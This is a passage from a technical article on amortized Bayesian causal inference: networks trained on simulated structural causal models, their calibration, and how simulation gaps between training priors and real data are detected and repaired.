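# Amortized Bayesian inference trained on synthetic causal worlds, and its uncertainty outside the training prior

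## How a network learns to infer causes from simulated worlds

Causal inference is the part of statistics that estimates what would happen if someone changed a system, such as by giving a patient a drug, raising an interest rate or switching off a gene. Often the only available data are observational, meaning they were recorded without anyone intervening in the system. A Bayesian analysis of such data starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the ways the system might work, and updates it with the data to get a posterior, which puts more probability on the ways that fit the data well. The exact calculation is usually infeasible for causal questions. Three variables allow 25 causal diagrams, the number grows faster than exponentially as variables are added, and each diagram needs a further calculation over the possible functions relating its variables.

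In amortized inference, developers write a program that simulates causal systems, train a neural network on a very large number of simulated datasets with known answers, and then freeze the network. Given a new dataset, the network returns an approximate posterior in a single pass, without further fitting. *Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026), a tutorial, describes several such networks, which estimate treatment effects on datasets they were not trained on. The generator prior is the distribution from which the simulator draws its systems, and every probability the network outputs is relative to that prior.

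### A world as a set of equations

A structural causal model (SCM) gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term, together with the distributions of the noise. The function that produces one variable is its mechanism. Stith and colleagues use an example with a background characteristic $X$, a treatment $T$ and an outcome $Y$:

$$x = u_1, \qquad t = x^2 + 1 + u_2, \qquad y = t - x + u_3,$$

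where the three noise terms are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one. Drawn as a diagram, the model has arrows from $X$ to $T$, from $X$ to $Y$ and from $T$ to $Y$. No route along the arrows leads back to its starting point, so the diagram is a directed acyclic graph (DAG).

To produce an ordinary dataset, a program draws the three noise terms and computes $x$, $t$ and $y$ in that order for each row. To simulate an intervention that fixes the treatment at $t_0$, written $do(T=t_0)$, the program replaces the second equation with $t = t_0$ and keeps the other two. The outcome becomes $y = t_0 - x + u_3$, which has mean $t_0$ and variance 2, so one more unit of treatment raises the average outcome by one unit.

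Selecting the rows in which the treatment happened to equal $t_0$ is different from setting the treatment to $t_0$. The difference is easiest to compute with a simpler treatment equation, $t = x + u_2$. Rows with a high $t$ then tend to have a high $x$ (on average $x = t/2$), and a high $x$ lowers the outcome. The average outcome among observed rows with treatment $t$ is therefore $t - t/2 = t/2$. A regression of $Y$ on $T$ alone gives a slope of one half, although the true slope under intervention is still one. The two slopes differ because $X$ is a confounder, a common cause of treatment and outcome. If the dataset includes $X$, an analyst can correct for it by comparing rows with the same $x$. If nobody measured $X$, it is a hidden confounder and the analyst cannot make this correction.

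The average treatment effect (ATE) is the average difference that an intervention makes across a whole population. The conditional average treatment effect (CATE) is the average difference among units with a given value of the covariates $X$.

### What observed data leave open

An analyst sees only the data, not the equations that generated it, and several sets of equations may be compatible with the same data. For example, two variables $A$ and $B$ may both be normal with mean zero and variance one, with a correlation of 0.8. In one world $A$ causes $B$, and $B = 0.8A$ plus noise of variance 0.36. In another $B$ causes $A$, and $A = 0.8B$ plus noise of variance 0.36. Both worlds generate the same joint distribution, so they fit an observational dataset of any size equally well. But setting $A$ to 2 moves the average of $B$ to 1.6 in the first world and leaves it at zero in the second. Worlds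 that generate the same distribution of observed data are called observationally equivalent.

Markov equivalence is the corresponding notion for graphs. Two DAGs are Markov equivalent when they imply the same conditional independences among the variables, and $A \to B$ and $B \to A$ are the smallest example, since neither implies any independence at all. Three variables with an arrow between every pair have the same problem. Dhir, Diaconu and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Interventional Distributions with Uncertain Causal Graphs through Meta-Learning*, compare two such graphs. If $Z$ is a confounder of $X$ and $Y$, the distribution of $Y$ under $do(X=x)$ is

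$$\int p(y \mid x,z)\,p(z)\,dz,$$

and if $Z$ is a mediator, lying on a path from $X$ to $Y$, it is

$$\int p(y \mid x,z)\,p(z \mid x)\,dz.$$

Every term in both formulas comes from the observed distribution, but the analyst cannot tell from the data which formula to use.

Restricting the class of possible worlds can supply one. Montagna, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying amortized causal discovery with transformers*, define a causal model as identifiable when no model with a different graph produces the same distribution of observed data. They list several classes with this property:

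- linear mechanisms with non-Gaussian noise (LiNGAM);
- nonlinear mechanisms with additive noise;
- the post-nonlinear model, which passes the sum of a mechanism and its noise through a further invertible nonlinear function;
- linear Gaussian models in which all noise terms have equal variance.

The additive-noise case shows how such a restriction helps. Regressing the effect on the cause leaves noise that is independent of the cause. Regressing the cause on the effect leaves a residual that still depends on the effect, except in special cases such as the linear Gaussian one. This asymmetry is visible in data, but it identifies the cause only if we assume that noise is additive.

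Stith and colleagues call a causal quantity identifiable, within an assumed set of worlds, if it has the same value in any two worlds of the set that share an observed distribution. The usual assumptions for identifying treatment effects are that the measured covariates account for all confounding and that each treatment has some chance of occurring at every covariate value. Observational data cannot test the assumption about confounding.

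A prior can also favour one causal direction without ruling out the other. Dhir, Ashman and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Meta-Learning Approach to Bayesian Causal Discovery* that a posterior can distinguish graphs within the same Markov equivalence class purely because of the prior's assumptions about functions. If one direction needs only mechanisms that are common under the prior and the reverse needs unusual ones, the posterior favours the first direction, and this preference is only as reliable as the prior over functions.

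### The training loop

Training repeats four steps, with small variations between systems.

1. The program draws a world from the generator prior: a DAG, a mechanism for each variable and the noise distributions.
2. It runs the equations to simulate an observational dataset.
3. It computes the truth that the network will have to infer. For a graph this means reading off the arrows of the simulated world. For an effect or an outcome, the program replaces the treatment equation and runs the world again.
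4. The network receives the dataset and returns a probability distribution over the possible answers. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the true answer, and gradient descent adjusts its weights to make that penalty smaller.

Most of these networks are transformers, in which each element of the input can draw on the others through learned weights, so a whole dataset can serve as one input. Montagna and colleagues trained their network on 15,000 simulated datasets of 1,500 rows each. Dhir and colleagues trained MACE-TNP, which predicts outcomes under intervention, on worlds with between 50 and 750 observational rows, plus enough interventional rows to bring the total to 1,000. The network made its predictions from the observational rows, and the interventional rows supplied the correct answers.

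This mismatch between input and target makes the task causal. Each row in the input has one treatment and the outcome that followed it, while the penalty depends on the outcome another treatment would have produced. Real observational datasets do not contain that other outcome, so simulation is nearly necessary. But the true average outcome for a given treatment and covariates may have no simple formula, and approximating it can take many runs of the simulated world for each query. *CausalPFN* (Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by having the simulated world generate the average outcome directly, then adding noise to produce the observed outcome.

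The logarithmic penalty discourages unfounded confidence. Suppose that half the simulated worlds have $A \to B$ and half have $B \to A$, and that all of them are linear Gaussian worlds whose data give no information about direction. A network that always answers 50% has a penalty of $-\ln 0.5$, or 0.69. One that always gives $A \to B$ a probability of 90% has a penalty of 0.11 when it is right and 2.30 when it is wrong, which averages 1.20. The best strategy is therefore to answer 50%.

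### Why a smaller loss means a better posterior

The same reasoning works for any target. Write $D$ for the dataset, $z$ for the true answer and $q_\theta(z \mid D)$ for the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ assigns to it. The average penalty, or prior-data loss, is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D,z}\left[-\log q_\theta(z \mid D)\right].$$

The simulator draws $D$ and $z$ together, from one world. Their joint distribution therefore factors into $p(D)\,p(z \mid D)$, where $p(z \mid D)$ is the exact posterior predictive distribution: the distribution of the unknown quantity after averaging over all worlds in the prior, weighted by their posterior probability. Substituting this gives

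$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[H\big(p(\cdot \mid D)\big)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid D)\,\|\,q_\theta(\cdot \mid D)\big)\right].$$

The term with $H$, the entropy, is the uncertainty that remains even for an exact Bayesian calculation, and it does not depend on the network. Training can therefore lower the loss only by lowering the other term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when the two agree. Training requires only samples from the simulator, not the exact posterior.

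Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) gave this derivation for ordinary prediction in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* and named the resulting models prior-data fitted networks (PFNs). The causal versions use a different $z$. If the network can represent the exact posterior predictive distribution, the best possible weights reproduce it. However, Nagler (2023) points out in *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* that the network normally can't represent the exact distribution, and that training never reaches those weights anyway.

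Researchers have compared trained networks with exact Bayesian answers in problems small enough for those answers to be known. Müller and colleagues used Gaussian processes, a standard prior over smooth functions, and found that the network's means and intervals were nearly identical to the exact ones. The match improved as the number of training datasets grew. *Universal priors* (2026) limited the prior in a non-causal estimation problem to 2, 5 or 10 candidate distributions so that the exact Bayes estimator could be computed. The transformer's distance from that estimator was small compared with the estimator's own regret, which is its excess error over the best achievable.

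Dhir and colleagues ran a causal check by training their graph-inferring network, BCNP, and two earlier ones, CSIvA and AVICI, on the two-variable linear Gaussian problem. The right answer is 50% for each direction. BCNP's sampled graphs had the arrow one way in 49.8% of cases, the other way in 49.0%, and no arrow in 1.2%. CSIvA gave 48.5% and 51.5%. AVICI produced no arrow in 32% of samples and arrows in both directions in 19%. It estimates the probability of each arrow separately, and its figures match two independent coin flips, each with a probability a little under one half. Each arrow has about the right probability but the combinations are wrong, so the form of a network's output can distort its posterior even with only two variables.

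All these checks used data from the training distribution, and the guarantee also depends on that distribution, because the expectation in the last formula averages over simulated datasets, weighted by how often the simulator produces them. Suppose one kind of dataset appears once in a million draws, and the network's answer to it is badly wrong, with a divergence of 5. That error adds only 0.000005 to the loss, so training puts almost no pressure on the network to correct it. Errors on datasets that the simulator never produces add nothing to the loss.

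The same limit applies to dataset size. TabPFN, a well-known PFN for predicting from tables, trained on datasets of up to about 1,000 rows, and its predictions keep improving on larger ones. But Nagler sees no reason to believe that a PFN behaves like a Bayesian posterior under any prior at sizes absent from training. Better point predictions on unfamiliar data are therefore weak evidence that the stated uncertainty is reliable.

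### Graphs, effects and outcomes

The target $z$ can be a graph, an effect or an outcome, and a stated uncertainty means something different in each case.

CSIvA, AVICI and BCNP return distributions over graphs. (GFlowNets, which build a graph arrow by arrow, have the same kind of output but a different training rule.) A distribution over graphs gives the probability that $T$ causes $Y$ and leaves the size of the effect open. To get from there to a prediction about an intervention, one has to work out the prediction for every graph $\mathcal{G}$ and every set of mechanisms $\mathbf{f}$, and then average:

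$$p(y \mid do(t), D) = \sum_{\mathcal{G}} \int p(y \mid do(t), \mathbf{f}, \mathcal{G})\; p(\mathbf{f} \mid \mathcal{G}, D)\; p(\mathcal{G} \mid D)\; d\mathbf{f}.$$

Other networks estimate causal effects directly. CausalPFN, from Balazadeh and colleagues, takes a dataset, a set of covariates and a treatment, and returns a distribution over the average outcome for units with those covariates under that treatment. The difference in average outcome between two treatments is a conditional average treatment effect (CATE), and its average over the units in the dataset is an average treatment effect (ATE). Sampling from the output gives credible intervals, which contain the quantity being estimated with a stated posterior probability.

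The third kind of output is a distribution over the outcome under an intervention. MACE-TNP produces this distribution as a weighted mixture of normal distributions, in effect computing the whole average above in one pass. *Do-PFN* (2025) also accounts for covariates, and proves that its training objective leads to an optimal approximation of this distribution with respect to the chosen prior.

The distribution over outcomes can be wide even when the effect is known with certainty. In the three-variable example, suppose that the data are unlimited and the assumptions make the effect identifiable. The distribution over the average outcome under $do(T=t_0)$ then shrinks to the single point $t_0$, but the distribution over outcomes keeps its variance of 2 because individual units still differ.

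### Calibration, and doubt that more data cannot remove

Coverage is the share of cases in which a stated interval contains the true value. A 95% interval is calibrated if its coverage is 95%. Similarly, when a calibrated network gives each of many possible arrows in causal graphs a 70% probability, about 70% of them exist.

Exact 95% posterior intervals contain the true value in 95% of worlds drawn from the prior. Given any dataset, the true value lies in the interval with posterior probability 0.95, and averaging over all the datasets that the simulator can produce gives 0.95 again. But coverage within one kind of world may be far from 95%. For example, 99% coverage in common worlds can make up for 60% in uncommon ones, so the average changes if the mix of worlds changes. Calibration alone also doesn't make a network useful, because a network that ignored the data and always reported the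 prior would be perfectly calibrated on simulated worlds. The prior-data loss also rewards using the data, which coverage does not measure.

Some of the uncertainty in a calibrated answer comes from having too few rows of data, and more observations of the same kind remove it. Some also comes from different causal worlds that would produce the same observational data, and only an experiment or an assumption from outside the data can reduce that part.

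Dhir and colleagues tested MACE-TNP on a linear Gaussian problem with two variables, where they could compute the exact posterior. They measured the distance from the network's output to that posterior and to the true distribution under intervention. When the noise variances were known, which makes the causal direction identifiable, both distances fell towards zero as the number of rows grew. Under a prior that left the direction unidentifiable, the distance to the exact posterior still fell towards zero, but the distance to the true distribution did not. The network had learned to approximate the exact posterior, including its uncertainty about the direction. Adding five rows of interventional data reduced the remaining distance to the true distribution, and adding more rows reduced it further.

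They found the same plateau with three variables. MACE-TNP came closer to the truth with every increase in sample size when the data included the confounder, but its distance from the truth levelled off above zero when they removed the confounder.

Balazadeh and colleagues state the general rule for average outcomes. As the data grow, the mean of the exact posterior converges to the true value for almost every world drawn from the prior if and only if the prior contains only worlds in which that value is identifiable. They conclude that a designer should exclude non-identifiable worlds. *Do-PFN* includes them so that its output can express the uncertainty they create.

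### Three ways a real world can differ from the prior

These results all concern worlds drawn from the generator prior, but real datasets come from outside the simulator, and the world behind one may have zero probability under the prior. Suppose the simulator contains only straight-line mechanisms, but the true treatment equation is $t = x^2 + 1 + u_2$, as in the example. Bayes' rule multiplies each world's prior probability by its fit to the data, so a world that starts at zero stays at zero however many rows are observed. The posterior therefore concentrates on straight-line worlds, which are all wrong. In this case the mismatch is visible in the data, since a plot of $T$ against $X$ would show a curve.

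Dhir and colleagues tested a less drastic mismatch. They trained one copy of MACE-TNP on mechanisms from Gaussian processes and another on mechanisms from random neural networks, then tested each copy on both kinds of data. The score is the negative log density of the true outcomes, so lower is better. On neural-network data, the mismatched copy scored 608.3 and the matching one 527.9. On Gaussian-process data, the mismatched copy scored 678.0 and the matching one 563.9, and the mismatched copy did worse than all four conventional graph-averaging methods in the comparison. A copy trained on both kinds of mechanism came close to the matching copies, scoring 531.0 on neural-network data and 583.9 on Gaussian-process data. The score depends on both accuracy and confidence, so we cannot tell from it whether the stated uncertainty became too narrow. The test worlds may also have been only improbable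 under the training prior, rather than impossible, since many Gaussian processes give some probability to functions close to almost any smooth curve.

A network may also fail to recognize a world that its prior allows but makes very rare. Suppose the prior gives curved mechanisms a probability of one in a million, and each row of the real data is 1.1 times as likely under the true curved world as under the best straight-line one. In an exact Bayesian calculation, about 145 rows bring the odds to even, and with more rows the curved world becomes the more probable one. A network trained on ten million simulated datasets has seen only about ten such worlds. It may have learned nothing from them, and more rows of real data do not make up for the lack of training examples.

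The remaining possibility cannot be detected from the data. For example, suppose $A$ and $B$ again have a correlation of 0.8, and the simulator contains only worlds in which $A$ causes $B$, but in reality $B$ causes $A$. The real dataset has exactly the same distribution as data from one of the simulated worlds, so no test of fit could detect the mismatch. When asked for the average of $B$ after an intervention that sets $A$ to 2, a well-trained network returns a narrow interval around 1.6, although the true average is zero.

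## What happens when real data could not have come from the simulator

*Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "simulation gap" for a mismatch like the curved treatment equation in the earlier example. The real process differs from the simulated one, so real datasets may fall outside the range of the training data. The paper's experiments cover textbook statistics, psychology and epidemiology, not causal graphs. But its networks learn from simulated datasets with the same logarithmic penalty as causal networks, so causal networks have the same weakness in principle.

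A simulation gap can cause two separate errors. If the assumed model is wrong, even an exact Bayesian calculation can give a wrong answer. The network may also fail to return that exact answer, because it was trained only on data the simulator can produce. A better network or a slower, exact algorithm can remove the network's error, but only changing the model can remove the model's error.

### An exact answer from a wrong model

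Suppose a simulator draws an unknown mean $\mu$ from a standard normal distribution, then draws 100 observations around it with standard deviation 1. Bayes' rule gives a normal posterior for $\mu$ with

$$\text{mean} = \frac{100}{101}\,\bar{x}, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{101}} \approx 0.0995,$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the sample mean. The 95% interval extends about 0.195 to either side of the posterior mean, whatever the data.

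Now suppose the real observations have standard deviation 5. The average of 100 of them has a standard error of $5/\sqrt{100} = 0.5$. The interval contains $\mu$ only when the average is within about 0.195 of $\mu$, so its coverage is about 30%. An analyst who knew the true standard deviation would report an interval with half-width about 0.88.

More data of the same kind do not improve coverage. With 10,000 observations, the interval and the typical error are both ten times smaller, so coverage stays at about 30%. The posterior converges on the correct mean but overstates its precision by a factor of nearly five.

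The mismatch is easy to see from the standard deviation of the 100 observations, which would be close to 5 here but is usually within about 0.1 of 1 under the simulator. The formula for the exact posterior, however, uses only $\bar{x}$. Every world in the prior has a standard deviation of 1, so the spread of the observations provides no evidence for one value of $\mu$ over another.

### The network's own error

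A network isn't given the formula, so it has to learn from examples that only the average of the 100 observations matters. Many functions match the average on simulated data but differ from it elsewhere. For example, a network might in effect clip every value to the range from −6 to 6 before averaging. Only about one simulated observation in 45,000 falls outside that range, so clipping adds almost nothing to the training loss. If the real data have a standard deviation of 5, nearly a quarter of the observations fall outside it, and the estimate of $\mu$ is on average nearly a quarter too close to zero. An exact calculation under the same wrong model would avoid this error because it would use the unclipped average.

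*BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an open-source library for amortized inference, contrasts such networks with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). MCMC handles one dataset at a time and samples from the posterior by a long random walk over parameter values. If the walk converges, it gives the posterior that Bayes' rule implies for the assumed model, however badly that model describes reality. Under a simulation gap, a network's output may instead reflect its training data and architecture, and need not be a Bayesian update for any model. In the example above, we could work out the exact posterior's 30% coverage in a few lines, but we have no such calculation for the network.

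Schmitt and colleagues point out that a perfectly trained network would match the exact posterior even on data from a different process, as long as the simulator gives such data some probability, however small, but finite training never produces a perfect network.

The network's posterior can be wrong even for data close to the training data. *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (Mishra, Habermann and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained on 1,024 simulations from a normal model with ten unknown means. When all ten observed values were close to 2, the network's posterior had almost zero width, although the exact posterior for each mean has a standard deviation of about 0.71 for any dataset. About 3% of simulated datasets lie at least that far from the centre of the training distribution, so the network had trained on roughly 30 of them,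 scattered in all directions of a ten-dimensional space.

Schmitt and colleagues isolated the network's error in a more realistic problem, a five-parameter drift-diffusion model of how people choose between two options. The model assumes that noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold. They trained a network on clean simulations, then contaminated 10% of the reaction times in the test data with fast guesses, slow responses like those caused by mind-wandering, or both. They also fitted the clean model to 100 datasets per condition with Stan, a standard MCMC program. Since both methods assumed the same wrong model, any difference between their posteriors is due to the network.

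| Test data | Distance between the network's posterior and Stan's (median) | Distance of the data from simulated data (median) |
|---|---|---|
| No contamination | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Fast guesses | 2.66 | 2.68 |
| Slow responses | 0.55 | 1.18 |
| Both | 1.90 | 2.33 |

Fast guesses increased the network's error more than tenfold. Slow responses roughly doubled it, although the 95% interval for that condition (0.23 to 1.01) overlaps the one for clean data (0.13 to 0.56). The error is measured as a distance, so it does not show whether the network's posteriors became too narrow, too wide or misplaced.

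### Measuring how far real data lie from simulated data

The last column of the table comes from a detection method that requires no real data during training. It works in four steps.

1. A summary network compresses each dataset $D$ into a short list of numbers, $h(D)$. An inference network turns this summary into a posterior $q(\theta \mid h(D))$ over the unknown parameters $\theta$.
2. During training, an extra penalty shapes the summaries of simulated datasets into a standard normal distribution. The loss becomes
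$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log q(\theta \mid h(D))\right] + \gamma\,\mathrm{MMD}^2\big[h(D),\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big],$$
where $\gamma$ sets the weight of the penalty.
3. After training, the analyst computes summaries for a fresh batch of simulated datasets and for the real ones, and measures the distance between the two groups.
4. To find out how large this distance gets by chance, the analyst repeats the comparison many times with simulated datasets in place of the real ones. A real distance above the 95th percentile raises an alarm, which sets the false-alarm rate at 5%.

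The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If $z$ and $z'$ are summaries of simulated datasets and $w$ and $w'$ are summaries of real ones, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[\kappa(z,z')] + \mathbb{E}[\kappa(w,w')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[\kappa(z,w)].$$

The function $\kappa$ measures similarity and is high for nearby points and close to zero for distant ones. The three terms cancel if both groups have the same distribution. If the groups lie apart, the similarity between them is lower, so the distance is larger.

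The method can flag a mismatch only if it shows up in the summary. Schmitt and colleagues tested it on a two-dimensional version of the normal example, with two unknown means and 100 observations per dataset. A network that summarized each dataset with two numbers flagged shifted priors but missed a wrong variance and contaminating noise. The inference requires only the two sample means, and a wrong variance barely changes their distribution. Raising the standard deviation of the observations from 1 to 5 raises the variance of the sample mean across datasets only from 1.01 to 1.25.

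A network with four summary numbers flagged all of these mismatches. However, when the variance was wrong or noise was added, its estimates were further from the exact posterior mean than those of the two-number network, which stayed fairly close. Schmitt and colleagues suggest there may be a trade-off between detection and accuracy. Accuracy here means agreement with the exact posterior, which may itself be badly overconfident. In the standard-deviation example, a network that relied only on the sample mean could reproduce the interval with 30% coverage without flagging the mismatch.

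They also give a small example of a mismatch in the data that the summary does not capture. The simulator draws two observations, each with variance 2, while the real process draws one with variance 1 and another with variance 3. For a given $\mu$, the average of the two has variance 1 in both cases, so if the summary is the average, the distance between the groups is zero.

Another experiment by Schmitt and colleagues resembles a test on a withheld class of mechanisms. They used a pre-trained image generator as the simulator and trained a network to infer 20 features of handwriting style from pictures of the digits 0 to 4. On the unseen digits 5 to 9, the root-mean-square error rose from 0.109 to between 0.745 and 0.993, and the distance rose from 0.02 to between 3.5 and 5.7. The digit 9 had the largest distance but the smallest error. In a second version, the network also received the digit's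 label. Extreme styles of the familiar digits raised the error from 0.124 to 0.896 but the distance only to 0.165, whereas new digits with comparable errors had distances above 2. Schmitt and colleagues regard the distance as a reliable proxy for how far to trust a posterior. These results support treating a large distance as a warning, but the error can also be large when the distance is small.

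The alarm also misses some gaps when there is little real data. Schmitt and colleagues took a model of the early COVID-19 epidemic in Germany, removed one component at a time, and tested data from the reduced models against the full one. With a 5% false-alarm rate and a single time series, the test flagged 99.8% of series from the model without the public-health intervention component, 78.9% from the model without the case-reporting component, and 63.1% from the model without the "carrier" stage of infection. With five series at a time, it flagged nearly all the data from the reduced models. The real German series from March and April 2020 passed, and Schmitt and colleagues concluded that the model was well specified for that period. That seems too strong a conclusion from one series, since about 37% of single series from the model without carriers would also pass.

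### Slower inference for the datasets that raise an alarm

When a check flags a dataset, the analyst has no usable posterior for it. In *Amortized Bayesian Workflow*, Li, Vehtari and colleagues (2024) keep the network's answer for datasets that pass a similar check and apply slower methods to the rest. They measure how far a dataset's summary lies from the mean of the training summaries, allowing for their covariance, and flag the dataset if that distance exceeds the 95th percentile of training distances.

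For flagged datasets they first try importance sampling. The network proposes parameter values, and each value $\theta$ receives the weight

$$w(\theta) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{q(\theta \mid D)}.$$

The numerator is proportional to the exact posterior, so the weights correct for values that the network proposes too often or too rarely. The correction fails if a few huge weights dominate. To detect this, a diagnostic measures how heavy the largest weights are. If the correction has failed, MCMC is run on the dataset, starting from the network's draws.

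The table gives the results for four problems. The workflow times include training, and the times for running MCMC on everything are estimates.

| Problem | Datasets | Flagged | Still unresolved at the end | Workflow (minutes) | MCMC on all (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme values | 1,000 | 477 | 33 | 15 | 85 |
| Binary regression | 10,000 | 481 | 0 | 5 | 688 |
| Perception in mice | 8,526 | 1,313 | 29 | 37 | 2,217 |
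| Human decisions | 15,000 | 1,502 | 121 | 659 | 11,594 |

The binary-regression datasets came from the training simulator, so all 481 flags were false alarms, close to the 5% rate that the threshold implies. The network's posteriors for those datasets were good, and checking them took only a few minutes. Checking takes longer when importance sampling fails often. In the decision problem, 675 of the 15,000 datasets went on to MCMC, which took 526 of the 659 minutes.

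Li and colleagues warn that a small distance does not guarantee an accurate posterior, so the first check may miss some bad ones. Importance sampling also requires the likelihood $p(D \mid \theta)$, the probability of the data given the parameters. This is a particular obstacle for causal networks that output effects directly, such as CausalPFN, because an average effect alone does not determine the probability of a dataset. A program can often compute that probability from a complete SCM with known noise distributions.

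Mishra and colleagues shift the extra cost to training. Their method uses a rearrangement of Bayes' rule,

$$p(D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(\theta \mid D)},$$

in which the left side does not depend on $\theta$. If they replace the exact posterior on the right with the network's output and the ratio varies with $\theta$, the output is wrong. They therefore add the variance of the logarithm of this ratio to the training loss. Computing it requires no true parameter values, so it can use real datasets. In the ten-dimensional normal problem, training with 32 additional unlabelled datasets restored nearly exact posteriors far outside the simulated range, and even four brought clear gains.

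The new loss improved results less evenly on real data. Mishra and colleagues modelled air traffic from 15 European countries to the United States and compared the network's posteriors with Stan's. For the coefficient linking one year's change in traffic to the next, the average distance from Stan's posterior was 0.161 without the new loss, 0.070 when the loss used real data from four countries, and 0.009 when it used all 15. For the noise parameter, the distances were 0.304, 0.282 and 0.011. The network trained with all 15 countries had already seen every dataset in the test. The method is also less accurate when a second network has to approximate the likelihood.

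Both repairs bring the network back to the exact posterior of the assumed model. In the standard-deviation example, a repair that worked completely would produce the interval with half-width 0.195 and 30% coverage.

Correcting the model's error requires a target other than the exact posterior. Elsemüller, Pratz and colleagues (2025), in *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?*, describe two alternatives: a posterior given adjusted data, and a posterior under an adjusted prior. They tested methods that train the summary network to make real and simulated summaries look alike, which in effect adjusts the data. This alignment helped when the real data contained noise that the simulator lacked, but it could fail when the prior was wrong. If the true parameter value is improbable under the prior, the evidence for it looks unusual, and alignment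 discards it. In causal networks, the generator prior covers the mechanisms, so alignment could also discard the evidence for an unfamiliar mechanism.

O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025), in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models*, instead learn an explicit model of the gap between simulated and real data together with the posterior. Their method needs several real observations but not their true parameters, and it outperformed earlier methods on multiple measures in their benchmarks. In principle, the error model could learn that real observations are more spread out than simulated ones and widen the intervals to match.

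Kühmichel and colleagues recommend including detection and repair in any amortized analysis. They advise checking how typical the real data are in summary space, and they describe repair as an active field of research. They write that the simplest solution is sometimes to add outliers to the simulator and retrain, although the network then loses some accuracy on clean data. For flagged datasets, they suggest importance sampling if a likelihood is available, and otherwise adapting the network's output at inference time. These repairs are separate from rescaling a network's confidence estimates, as CausalPFN does.

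### Mismatches that the distance cannot flag

Schmitt and colleagues call a simulator well specified if the distribution of its data is close enough to that of the real data. A simulator can meet this definition and still give wrong causal answers, as in the earlier example where it has the arrow between $A$ and $B$ the wrong way round. Real and simulated datasets have the same distribution there, so their summaries do too, however many numbers the summary contains. The test therefore raises an alarm in 5% of cases, just as it would if the simulator were right. Some forms of hidden confounding also leave the observed distribution unchanged.

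The repairs do not help here either, because the whole error comes from the prior. The real data are typical of the training data, so a well-trained network already matches the exact posterior. MCMC under the same prior would give the same narrow interval around the wrong value.

An analyst can find out how much the answer depends on the prior. Wang, Evans and Nott (2025), in *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference*, use amortized networks to compute posteriors for a class of priors and report the range of the results. Kühmichel and colleagues describe a related option, a network that also takes a description of the prior as input, so the analyst can change the prior without retraining. In the two-variable example, suppose the prior gives probability $\pi$ to $A \to B$ and $1-\pi$ to $B \to A$. The data cannot change these probabilities, so the posterior mean for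 the average of $B$ when $A$ is set to 2 is $1.6\pi$, which ranges from 0 to 1.6 as $\pi$ goes from 0 to 1. This range includes the true value, zero, only because the class of priors allows $B \to A$.

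## Two-variable tests of a causal discovery transformer on unseen mechanisms

Causal discovery is the task of inferring a causal graph from data. In the smallest case, the analyst has two dependent variables and must decide which one causes the other. Conventional methods rely on a theorem showing that the direction is identifiable under some assumption, such as linear mechanisms with non-Gaussian noise, which is often hard to test. Lopez-Paz, Muandet and colleagues (2015), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Cause-Effect Inference*, proposed learning the decision rule from labelled examples instead. Their method turns each two-variable dataset into a list of numbers describing its distribution and trains a classifier to predict the direction from that list. They expected this approach to handle complex data-generating processes and greatly reduce the need to work out identifiability conditions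 in advance.

The classifier found the right direction for about 82% of the Tübingen pairs, a collection of 82 real two-variable datasets with known causes. That is too few for training, so Lopez-Paz and colleagues trained it on 10,000 simulated pairs. In each one, the cause came from a mixture of normal distributions, the mechanism was a smooth curve, and the noise was normal and additive. The method therefore still relied on the additive-noise assumption through its simulator. They also chose the simulator's settings to make its output resemble the unlabelled Tübingen data. Their theory also depends on the training distribution, since it defines a problem as identifiable when that distribution gives each joint distribution only one label. Linear Gaussian pairs fail this condition because they would get both labels equally often.

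Montagna and colleagues tested the 2015 hope by training networks on one class of mechanisms and testing them on another. They used CSIvA, a transformer introduced in *Learning to Induce Causal Structure* (2022). CSIvA takes a whole dataset as input. Its layers alternate between comparing the variables within a row and comparing the rows of one variable, and they produce a summary of each variable. A second set of layers then fills in the adjacency matrix $A$, a grid with a 1 wherever there is an arrow and a 0 elsewhere. It does this one entry at a time, and each entry depends on the earlier ones:

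$$q_\theta(A \mid D) = \prod_{l=1}^{d^2} q_\theta(A_l \mid A_1, \dots, A_{l-1}, D),$$

where $d$ is the number of variables. The output is a probability for every possible graph, and training uses the logarithmic penalty. The original network can also take interventional data, but Montagna and colleagues gave it only observational data.

### Three classes of mechanism

All the mechanisms in the study have the form

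$$\text{effect} = f_2\big(f_1(\text{cause}) + N\big),$$

where $N$ is noise independent of the cause and $f_2$ is invertible. Restricting the two functions gives three of the identifiable classes listed earlier:

- In the linear non-Gaussian class (LiNGAM), $f_2$ changes nothing, $f_1$ multiplies the cause by a constant and $N$ is not normal. The constants were between 0.5 and 3 in absolute value.
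- In the nonlinear additive-noise class, $f_2$ again changes nothing, but $f_1$ is nonlinear. The simulator used small neural networks with random weights for $f_1$.
- In the post-nonlinear class, $f_2$ is nonlinear too. In the simulator it cubed the sum of $f_1$ and the noise.

The noise came from standard families such as the uniform, exponential and Gumbel distributions, or from a random distribution made by passing normal draws through another random neural network. The experiments on mechanisms all used the neural network noise, so that only the mechanism differed between training and testing.

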